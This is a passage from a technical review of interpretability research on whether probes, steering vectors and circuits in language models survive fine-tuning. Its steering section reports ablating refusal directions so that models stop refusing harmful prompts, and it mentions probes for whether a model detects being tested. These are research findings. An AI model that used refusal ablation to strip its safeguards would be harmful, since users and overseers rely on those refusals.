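|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

These percentages include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the personal-information probes must have had large drops in more than four out of five fine-tuned cells.

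Part of the difference between targets comes from where each probe started. The formula above predicts that a probe losing 20% of its class separation would fall to 0.794 if it started at 0.848, and to 0.975 if it started at 0.993. Only the first drop reaches 0.05. But the median changes correspond to losing roughly 31% of the separation for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance, so the targets also differ in how much separation they lose. Duan suggests that a narrow feature such as the presence of an address may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the adapters were also trained specifically on text with personal information.

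Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells to find out whether the information had disappeared. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so in most of these cells fine-tuning had kept the information but changed its direction. Because 98.1% is a median, a few cells could still have lost the information entirely.

Bakker and Louizos repeated the test on the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct, using XSTest prompts and refusal training on 256 or 512 examples. Averaged over six layers, the AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.080 to 0.098 in the smaller model and 0.048 to 0.081 in the larger one. Quantization alone lowered it by at most 0.036. This confirms that fine-tuning lowers AUC more than quantization does, but the losses from fine-tuning are larger than others have found on XSTest. XSTest was Duan's most stable target, with a median loss of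 at most 0.010 even after fine-tuning, and Tsatsos found almost no loss on it in much more heavily trained models.

Several design choices could explain the gap. Tsatsos chose the best layers for the base model, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over fixed layers, so one badly affected layer could lower their mean. Tsatsos also averaged the last eight tokens of plain prompts, while Duan used only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to form its answer. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. Token position did matter in a small check by Duan, where probes that read response tokens lost 0.082 and those that read the prompt lost 0.030.

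### How much fitting a realignment may do

Duan also repaired probes without labels. For each model, update and layer, Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a map $A$ from the updated activations back to the original ones, and then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and the map repaired the other 111, meaning that the probe regained at least half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. The typical recovery exceeded this threshold. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

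This doesn't show that the direction stayed in place. For an updated activation $y$,

$$w\cdot(Ay)+b=(A^\top w)\cdot y+b,$$

so a frozen probe with a linear map in front of it is simply a different linear probe on the later model, with the direction $A^\top w$. Like a fresh probe, it shows that the property is still linearly readable. Its advantage is that one map, fitted without labels, can serve every probe at that layer.

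How much a successful map shows depends on how flexible it is. For activations with 1,152 dimensions, as in Gemma 3 1B, the options are:

| Map | Numbers to fit | Changes it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| Shift | 1,152 | One vector added to every activation |
| Shift and rescaling of each coordinate | 2,304 | Also stretching along the coordinates |
| Shift and rotation | 664,128 | A shift and any rotation |
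| Any affine map | 1,328,256 | Any shift and invertible linear change |

An affine map can usually match 1,000 pairs of activations exactly, even if they are paired at random, because each output coordinate has 1,153 adjustable numbers and only 1,000 values to match. A good fit on those pairs therefore isn't evidence of a real correspondence between the two versions. Duan tested on prompts not used to fit the map. Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs as controls, and both made the probes much worse, which shows that the map had learned a real correspondence. However, Duan doesn't give the form of the matrix or the number of pairs, so it is hard to judge how much of the match came from the fitting itself.

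A map can work on new prompts even when the two models share no mechanism by descent. Chen and colleagues jointly fitted affine maps in both directions between models of different sizes, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. They ran text through the lower layers of GPT-2 small, mapped the activations, and finished the computation in GPT-2 medium. The loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. A probe fitted on Pythia 70M and applied to mapped activations from Pythia 160M was also about as accurate as a probe fitted on the larger model. Neither model in these pairs was trained from the other, so no mechanism can have persisted between them.

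Laubrock's stitched checkpoints are better evidence of persistence because he passed the activations directly from one checkpoint to the other without fitting anything. If a comparison of two stages does need a map, it makes sense to report the least flexible one that works, and to fit it on text unrelated to the property being probed, such as web pages for a probe that detects unsafe requests. Fitting the same kind of map between two separately trained models shows how much of the match to expect without shared training history.

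Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a set of anchor prompts and describe each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. A probe fitted on these angles can then be moved to a model of any width. The "local" version uses one layer, and the "global" version joins the activations of several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. After refusal training, the changes in AUC were:

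| Model | Ordinary probe | Global anchored | Global, new anchor activations | Local anchored | Local, new anchor activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.033 to −0.042 | −0.032 to −0.065 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.026 to −0.076 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.001 to −0.012 | −0.002 to −0.015 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.033 to −0.067 |

Global anchored probes transferred best, but the extra layers may explain this as much as the anchors do. An ordinary probe on the same six layers joined together would have been the natural control. In the larger model, local anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones in most settings. Replacing the angle with its cosine increased the global probes' loss in the 3B model to between 0.063 and 0.077.

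For the last column for each version, the researchers recomputed the anchors' activations with the updated model. If training had only rotated the whole space, every angle would have stayed the same and the loss would have disappeared. Recomputing the anchors roughly halved the local probes' loss in the 7B model, so part of the movement may have been common to all prompts. It made the global probes worse in several cases.

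Anchored probes are a poor test of whether a direction persisted, because they can also work between separately trained models. On MMLU questions, probes moved directly from one model to another averaged 0.959, compared with 0.962 for probes fitted on the model being tested. Transfer sometimes fails, though. A probe that predicts whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 0.524 when moved from another model to GPT-OSS 20B, while one fitted on GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.787.

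### Readable and used

A probe that transfers shows that information persists but, like any classifier fitted separately from the model, not that the model uses it.

A probe may also transfer because the property is readable from the words of the prompt, which are the same for both models. Tsatsos checked this with a classifier that used only the text. It scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes on the base models. On the second test set it scored 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so for some models the probe did little better than the text classifier.

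In Laubrock's experiment with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," probes fitted on each checkpoint separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still used this information poorly in their answers, and post-training fixed this. Because the probes' AUC was near 1 both before and after training, it couldn't show the improvement.

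Conversely, a signal can become easier to read but have little to do with what the model says. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to successive checkpoints of Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion weights to detect whether the model was being tested. The probe directions after SFT, DPO and the final reasoning stage were nearly identical (cosine at least 0.998), but their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Post-training also made the property easier to read, but the correlation between the probe's reading and whether the model mentioned being tested was never above 0.05 in the base models or 0.15 in the final ones.

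## Testing whether a steering vector from one stage works on another

Steering tests whether the later model responds to the direction a frozen probe uses, which the probe can't show even if it works perfectly. The researcher takes a direction from one model, adds it to the other model's activations during a forward pass, and checks how the output changes.

### Extracting and applying a steering vector

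The usual way to get such a direction, called a steering vector, is to subtract two averages. Take a set $A$ of texts with some property, such as true statements, and a set $B$ without it. Run both through a model, record the activation $h(s)$ of each text $s$ at one layer and token position, and compute

$$v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}h(s)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}h(s).$$

Researchers apply the vector in two ways. Addition replaces each activation $h$ with $h+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength, and tests whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation replaces $h$ with $h-\hat v(\hat v\cdot h)$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. This removes the activation's component along $v$ and tests whether the behaviour depends on that component. With $h=(3,4)$ and $v=(2,0)$, addition at $\lambda=1$ gives $(5,4)$ and ablation gives $(0,4)$. Doubling the length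 of $v$ changes the result of addition but not of ablation.

A transfer test takes a vector from one model (the donor) and puts it into another (the recipient). Only the vector comes from the donor, so if the recipient starts refusing harmless requests, its own later layers must have turned that direction into a refusal. This is causal evidence that the recipient responds to the donor's direction, but not that the two models share one mechanism, because different directions can have the same effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of more than 800 "orthogonal" vectors that made a model write code. In the paper's own experiments, vectors forced to be orthogonal to a successful one performed worse, so it is unclear how often different directions have the same effect.

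To compare transfers across models, divide the effect of the donor's vector by the effect of the recipient's own:

$$G_{D\to R}=\frac{S_R(v_D)-S_R(0)}{S_R(v_R)-S_R(0)}.$$

Here $S_R(v)$ is the recipient's score with vector $v$, and $S_R(0)$ is its score without steering. This normalized gain is 1 if the donor's vector works as well as the recipient's own, 0 if it has no effect, and negative if it makes the score worse. The donor is the earlier model in forward transfer and the later model in backward transfer. Forward transfer directly tests persistence, meaning whether the later model still responds to the earlier model's direction.

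### Truthfulness transfers forward

Du and colleagues extracted a truthfulness vector from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They read it from the last token of each statement at layer 12 and added it at layers 8 to 12, with $\lambda=1$ to push towards "TRUE" and $\lambda=-1$ to push towards "FALSE". For each kind of statement, they extracted the vector from five other kinds. If $P$ is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over false statements, and $\tilde P$ is the same quantity after steering, the intervention effect is

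$$\frac{\tilde P-P}{1-P}.$$

For false statements, the effect is the share of the distance to a fully confident "TRUE" that the vector covers. The effect for true statements is defined in the same way, with "FALSE" as the goal.

The three models' vectors reportedly have high cosine similarity, and they are close to interchangeable. On statements about cities, the base vector had an effect of 0.90 in the Instruct model, compared with 0.88 for the Instruct model's own vector, a normalized gain of 1.02. Over six kinds of statement, the gain ranged from 0.96 to 1.06 in the Instruct model and from 1.01 to 1.03 in the SFT model. It ranged from 1.00 to 1.03 in Mistral 7B Instruct.

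The intervention effect can reach 0.5 even if the push doesn't reverse the model's answers, which makes some of these gains less impressive. If a model answers "FALSE" to every false statement with certainty, then $P=-1$. A push that only destroyed its ability to tell true from false, leaving both answers equally likely, would give $\tilde P=0$ and an effect of 0.5. The effects on cities are well above that, but those on general scientific facts were only 0.62 and 0.66 in the Instruct model. The push can also reverse an answer. With the base vector, the Instruct model gave "TRUE" a probability of 0.94 for the statement that Paris is in China.

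### Refusal mostly does not

For refusal, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They tried every layer and token position and kept the most effective vector. They added it on 100 harmless prompts, where it should cause refusals, and ablated it on 100 harmful prompts, where it should prevent them. The scores in the table are the share of responses that open with a refusal phrase. I computed the normalized gains from these scores.

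| Recipient | Intervention | No vector | Own vector | Base vector | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Add, harmless prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Add, harmless prompts | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | Add, harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Add, harmless prompts | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
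| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B chat | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

They conclude that refusal directions transfer only to a limited extent from earlier to later training stages, which is clearly right for the Llama Instruct and Gemma models. They also count Qwen as a failure, but ablating the base model's vector in the Qwen chat model removed almost as many refusals as ablating the chat model's own. They treat the 0.85 for the Llama SFT model as an anomaly and suggest that DPO later reduced the model's tendency to refuse, but the Instruct model doesn't descend from that SFT model.

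The two post-trained Llama models are more similar to each other than to their base model. Adding the SFT vector to the Instruct model made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and ablating the vector cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 36%. The cosine similarity between the base vector and either post-trained vector was reportedly very low.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post by Kissane and others, found that refusal vectors from instruction-tuned models make base models refuse. Du and colleagues cite this result, but their own tables include no test of this backward transfer.

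### What the asymmetry could mean

If post-training had created both the refusal direction and the later layers' response to it, adding the post-trained vector to a base model should not make it refuse. Transfer from the post-trained model back to the base model is therefore evidence that post-training did not create the whole mechanism.

The base model's later layers may instead already be able to turn the direction into a refusal, even though harmful requests don't activate it. Subtracting averages in the base model would then miss the direction. Galichin and colleagues' result in Gemma 2 2B fits this explanation, since latents learned from the base model alone were enough to control most of the chat model's refusals.

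The extraction may also have failed. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts. Averaging over all of them shrinks the refusal part of the vector to about a fifth, while unrelated differences between the two prompt sets, such as topic and wording, keep their full size. Ablating the base vector in the base model lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 0.21 to 0.17, although adding it raised the rate on harmless prompts from 0.01 to 0.59. The base vector also came from the fourth token from the end, while the Instruct vector came from the last. This difference in position can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma the layer and position were the same for both models and transfer still failed.

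To help separate a missing trigger from a failed extraction, researchers can run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and measure how far each prompt's activations lie along the post-trained vector. If the harmful prompts lie further along it, the base model already links them to refusal and the extraction failed. If they don't, post-training supplied the link.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

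A steering vector can also be trained instead of computed from averages. Sinii and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and added one vector, initialized at zero, to the residual stream after each layer. They then trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the vectors raised average accuracy on six tests from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% from training all the weights.

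They then moved complete sets of vectors between models of the same family. Each number is the normalized gain:

| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from Instruct | Vectors from Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
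| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.74 | 1 | – |

For mathematics, forward transfer works better than backward transfer, the reverse of the pattern for refusal. Vectors from a base model kept 0.55 to 0.94 of their effect in the Instruct model, while vectors from an Instruct model kept only 0.28 to 0.38 in the base model. The paper concludes that fine-tuning and instruction tuning largely preserve the directions that improve mathematics.

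I think the evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 35.8% without vectors and 38.9% with its own vectors, so the gains of 0.55 and −0.34 correspond to changes of +1.7 and −1.0 percentage points. The Llama results depend on the prompt format. The gain of 0.74 comes from running the Instruct model with the same plain-text template as the base model. With the template used for the Instruct model in the main experiments, the base vectors changed its score from 11.8% to 11.7%, a gain of about zero, and backward transfer disappeared too.

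The vectors may also raise accuracy in ways that have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers trained a vector only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Reducing randomness in sampling can also raise accuracy. Without vectors, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 11.7% when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probability and 21.5% when it always chose the most likely token. With its trained vectors, it scored 25.8%. A vector that only made predictions more confident could therefore produce much of the gain, and it might transfer between related models even if those models had no shared way of reasoning.

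### Instruction vectors steer some base models

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested backward transfer on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. To find the attention heads that represent the instruction, they gave the model a prompt with uninformative text in place of the instruction. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output under real instructions, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They summed these average outputs over the 20 most effective heads to get the task's vector, and added it a third of the way through the layers, with only the question in the prompt.

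In three base models, vectors from the post-trained version raised accuracy almost to the level the post-trained model reached with the same vectors. These vectors also worked better than ones from the base models' own responses to instructions. In the Llama 3.2 base models, the transferred vectors had almost no effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

Where this works, it fits the idea of a missing trigger, because the base model can do the task once it has the vector, but the instruction alone doesn't produce a good one. The post-trained vector's advantage could come partly from its size, though. Davidson and colleagues found that, for some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much as adding two different ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also responded poorly to its own instruction vectors at the fixed layer they chose, which makes vectors from any other model look better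 by comparison.

They also extracted instruction vectors from four stages of OLMo 2 7B and tested each in its own model. The vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage barely changed them. This shows at which stages instructions begin to produce a usable vector, but testing whether one stage's vector works in the next would require transferring vectors between neighbouring stages.

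### The best probe is not the best steering vector

It would be convenient to fit one direction and use it both as a frozen probe and as a steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this works, using instruction-tuned models from three different families, so their results don't compare training stages. They built a continuous range of directions,

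$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and $\lambda$ is now a regularization setting, not a strength. With a small $\lambda$, the direction avoids coordinates that vary a lot within a class, which suits a probe. With a large $\lambda$, it approaches the plain difference of means.

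Suppose two classes differ by $\Delta\mu=(4,3)$, and the variance within each class is 100 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The ideal probe direction is proportional to $(0.04,3)$, almost entirely the second coordinate. It separates the classes with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means. But its cosine with the difference of means is 0.61, so if behaviour responds to movement along $\Delta\mu$, steering along the probe direction has about 61% of the effect of steering the same distance along $\Delta\mu$.

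For truthfulness and sentiment, probing reached its best AUC, 0.96 to 0.98, near $\lambda=\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average variance within a class per dimension. Steering worked best at larger values, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two were about equally strong, so the loss in steering effect from using a probe direction depends on the concept.

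Sadeghi and Becker then moved both kinds of direction between the models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance AUC. Transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect, less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss in steering. Moving a direction between two stages of one model requires no map, so the gap between probe and steering transfer could be smaller there. The gap is still a reason to test steering separately when a frozen probe transfers well.

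### Ways a transfer result can mislead

The same vector can affect one model more than another because their activations differ in length. A vector of length 10 is 10% as long as an activation of length 100 but only 5% as long as one of length 200. Du and colleagues added refusal vectors at their original lengths, so some of the failures with addition might be due to a short vector from the base model. Length can't explain the failures with ablation, which uses only the vector's direction. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each added vector to the length of the activation, but this didn't make the models comparable, and they still set Gemma's strength to a tenth of the others' because its activations were so much larger.

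A vector can also score well by damaging the model. The refusal score counts any response that opens with a phrase such as "I don't", so a vector that made the model begin every answer that way would score 1 even if the rest were nonsense. To guard against this, Sadeghi and Becker compare vectors at strengths that shift the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, measured as a KL divergence. They note that vectors that disrupt neutral text equally may not disrupt the task equally.

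A transfer test also needs a random vector as a control, because adding any vector can change some behaviours. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random vector with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Du and colleagues report no such control. To account for the random vector's effect, its score can replace $S_R(0)$ in the normalized gain. If the recipient's own vector scores 0.62, the donor's 0.60, a random one 0.50 and no vector 0, this lowers the gain from 0.97 to 0.83.

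Steering vectors trained at different layers can work about equally well while changing the activations in different directions. Sinii and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a single vector trained at layer 14 raised accuracy to 40.0%, and one trained at layer 18 raised it to 37.5%. By layer 18, the change that the layer-14 vector had made to the activations had an average cosine of only 0.18 with the layer-18 vector. A low cosine between an earlier and a later model's vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, unless both vectors come from the same layer.

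## Comparing which components cause the behaviour

A steering vector tests one direction that the researcher chose in advance. To find which layers, tokens and attention heads a model relies on for an answer, researchers copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They can then check whether the same ones matter in the earlier and later models.

### Activation patching on one pair of statements

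Activation patching needs two inputs that differ only in the fact of interest. Du and colleagues paired true and false statements with the same object but different subjects, such as "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Seattle is in France." The two statements must split into the same number of tokens, so that each token in one has a counterpart in the other. The prompt ends with "This statement is:", and the score is

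$$M=\ln\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}.$$

The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the true statement and save the activation at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the false statement and record $M$.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but at one layer and token overwrite the activation with the one saved from the true statement. Let the remaining layers finish and record $M$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token.

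Suppose the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.95 on the true statement and 0.05 on the false one, and "FALSE" the rest. The scores are 2.94 and −2.94. If patching the city token at layer 10 raises the probability of "TRUE" to 0.80, the score becomes 1.39, so patching this one activation restores 74% of the difference between the two scores. Patching the first word, "The", has no effect at any layer, because its activations don't depend on the city name that comes later and are therefore identical in both runs.

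The results form a causal-effect map, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. A large effect means that the activation is enough to shift the answer, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher copies activations from the false statement into the run on the true one. If two places hold the same information, either may be enough to shift the answer, though neither is necessary on its own.

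### The gradient approximation

For the eight-token Seattle sentence in a model with 26 layers, a map takes 208 patched runs per pair of statements. Testing every attention head, or every connection between heads, takes far more. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

$$M(a')-M(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M.$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the run being patched, $a'$ is its replacement, and the gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how the score responds to a small change in $a$. With $a=(1,2)$, $a'=(3,1)$ and a gradient of $(0.5,0.3)$, the estimated effect is $2\times0.5-1\times0.3=0.7$. The whole map takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

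The formula extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line, so it fails when the response bends. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used a version that averages the gradient at $m=5$ points on the way from one activation to the other:

$$\left|(a'-a)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla M(a_k)\right|.$$

This also solves a problem with one common score, the KL divergence from the unpatched output. When nothing has changed, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and the simple formula would give every component a score of zero.

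Researchers can check these estimates by actually patching the connections. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of four models that change during fine-tuning with the parts they rely on for the task. In every model and task, patching the connections with the highest estimated importance hurt performance much more than patching the same number of random ones.

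### Circuits

Each attention head and feed-forward part of a model passes its output to all later parts through the residual stream, so the model is a network with these parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes or edges that produces a behaviour. Researchers find one by scoring the edges, keeping the strongest, and disabling everything else, for example by replacing each disabled head's output with its average. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains. If the full model answers 80% of questions correctly and the circuit alone answers 72%, its faithfulness is 90%.

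Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's own behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. Wang and colleagues found circuits with more than 80% faithfulness for most of their arithmetic tasks in a model that still got most of the answers wrong.

### Correlating two maps

These are the correlations between Du and colleagues' base and post-trained maps for the Llama 3.1 8B family, with each map averaged over all statement pairs. The largest difference is the biggest gap between the two maps at any single layer and token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

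| Statements | Pairs | Instruct: correlation | Instruct: largest difference | SFT: correlation | SFT: largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 238 | 0.992 | 0.4 | 0.996 | 0.2 |
| Cities, negated | 215 | 0.985 | 0.4 | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| "Larger than" | 406 | 0.997 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.1 |
| "Smaller than" | 487 | 0.981 | 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.5 |
| Spanish words | 25 | 0.995 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.2 |
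| Spanish words, negated | 33 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.5 |
| From the SFT data | 55 | 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.997 | 0.2 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training hardly changes where the model stores knowledge. The maps agree on the main places, which are the subject, the object and the last token. But the correlations look more precise than they are, because the maps are coarse. Du and colleagues set the weaker half of each map's range to zero and sorted the stronger half into ten equal bins with values from 0.1 to 1.

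Suppose two models' maps have 400 cells each. The same 40 cells have an effect of 1 in both maps. The other 360 have effects spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, with no relation between the two models. The raw maps correlate at about 0.78. Binning sets all 360 weak cells to 0 in both maps, which raises the correlation to exactly 1. A post-trained model could therefore use a new set of moderately important places without lowering the score.

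Binning also hides the size of the effects, because each map is binned over its own range. Suppose patching moves one model's score from −6 to 6, which reverses its answer, and another's from −6 to −2, which doesn't. If the effects have the same pattern, the two binned maps are identical.

Even the binned maps can differ locally. On the "smaller than" statements, the Instruct map differs from the base map by 0.5 at one of the numbers being compared, more than a fifth of the map's original range. The correlation is still 0.981 because most cells are zero in both maps.

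### Copying activations from one model to the other

A map shows where information has an effect, but not how the model encodes it. Each model's map comes from its own activations, which its later layers can always use. If post-training had changed how the model encodes a city's country, but kept the fact at the same layers and tokens, the two maps would still match.

Cross-model patching can detect such a rewrite. The researcher saves an activation from one model's run on the true statement and inserts it into the other model's run on the false one. Du and colleagues used this method and found that base activations work in the post-trained models, but post-trained activations often don't work in the base models. So the models don't represent the facts interchangeably, even though their maps correlate at 0.98 or more.

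This is better evidence about mechanisms than the correlations, but Du and colleagues present it as heat maps with no summary score, so it is hard to tell how often or how badly the reverse direction fails. Success in the forward direction shows that the later model can still use the old encoding, but not that it does so in an ordinary run. Failure in the reverse direction could mean that the base model's layers cannot use a new encoding of the fact, or that something else in the transplanted activation, such as a different overall length, disrupts them. One way to separate these explanations is to insert the later model's activation for the same false statement. If that alone disturbs the base model's answer, the failure has little to do with how the models encode truth.

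The location of the patch also matters. In the final layers, the activation at the last token already contains a nearly finished answer, so a successful patch there shows little more than that both models produce the word "TRUE" in the same way.

### A circuit that survived fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that used circuits and cross-model patching together. The task was to track objects in seven boxes. After a text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", the model had to complete "Box F contains the". The study compared Llama 7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic (Goat with LoRA and FLoat without).

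They found Llama's circuit with path patching, which patches only the connection between two chosen nodes. The circuit consists of 72 attention heads in four groups, with all feed-forward parts left intact. They then switched off all attention heads outside this circuit in all four models. The same search in Goat gave a circuit of 175 heads. The table shows accuracy; chance is 0.14.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit alone | Goat's circuit alone |
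|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat 7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat 7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Llama's circuit recovers 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score almost zero. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned models still use the same heads.

The same result looks different when measured by overlap. Counted group by group, Goat's circuit contains 54 of Llama's 72 heads, and the Jaccard overlap is only $54/193$, or 0.28. Prakash and colleagues describe Goat's circuit as approximately a superset of Llama's and infer that fine-tuning added components. But part of the difference in size comes from the researchers' choices. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cut-off, and they started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for Goat before removing the unimportant ones. Goat's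 circuit also raises Llama's accuracy to 0.77, so at least some of the additional heads were already useful before fine-tuning. Running one model's circuit in the other is therefore more informative than counting shared heads.

Models that share heads could still use them to compute different things, so the researchers also tested what each group of heads carries. For example, one prompt might place a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z and ask about Box X, while another places a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C and asks about Box C. The researchers copied a group's output from the second run into the first. If the answer becomes "cross", the heads carry a position (the third object). If it becomes "computer", they carry the object itself. In all four models, two groups carried the position and the last group carried the object. Of these methods, this one comes closest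 to showing that a mechanism persisted, but it tests only the variables the researchers thought of.

Finally, they copied the outputs of individual groups of heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama on the same prompt. Copying the last group raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. But these heads retrieve the answer and write it almost directly to the output, so copying them is nearly the same as copying the answer. The more interesting result is that copying the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy substantially, even though Llama's own later heads had to use the copied signal.

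Activations from a further-trained model therefore worked in its parent, whereas such transfers often failed in Du and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of selected heads on a task that Llama could already do fairly well, while Du and colleagues replaced the entire residual stream at one token after much more varied post-training.

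### Do connections change more than components?

Wang and colleagues argue that studies like this one underestimate change because they choose tasks the starting model already handles. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of arithmetic problem. The model's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18% to about 80%. At the start and at ten later checkpoints, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and counted how many nodes and edges entered or left it. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes, relative to the size of the starting circuit. The pattern also held with full fine-tuning and in two larger models. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between existing components.

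Edges would change more than nodes even if the changes were random, because a node leaves the circuit only when all its edges do. If each edge independently has a 30% chance of falling below the cut-off between two checkpoints, a node with three edges has a $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, chance of leaving. The measure also adds up changes between consecutive checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and returns counts twice. Wang and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes when only the test problems change, but they report this separately and don't subtract it from the change due to training.

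Another of their experiments suggests that the edge changes aren't just noise. They gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the same capacity. The edge counts therefore identify layers worth training, but they don't show that the model solves the problems through new connections.

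### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

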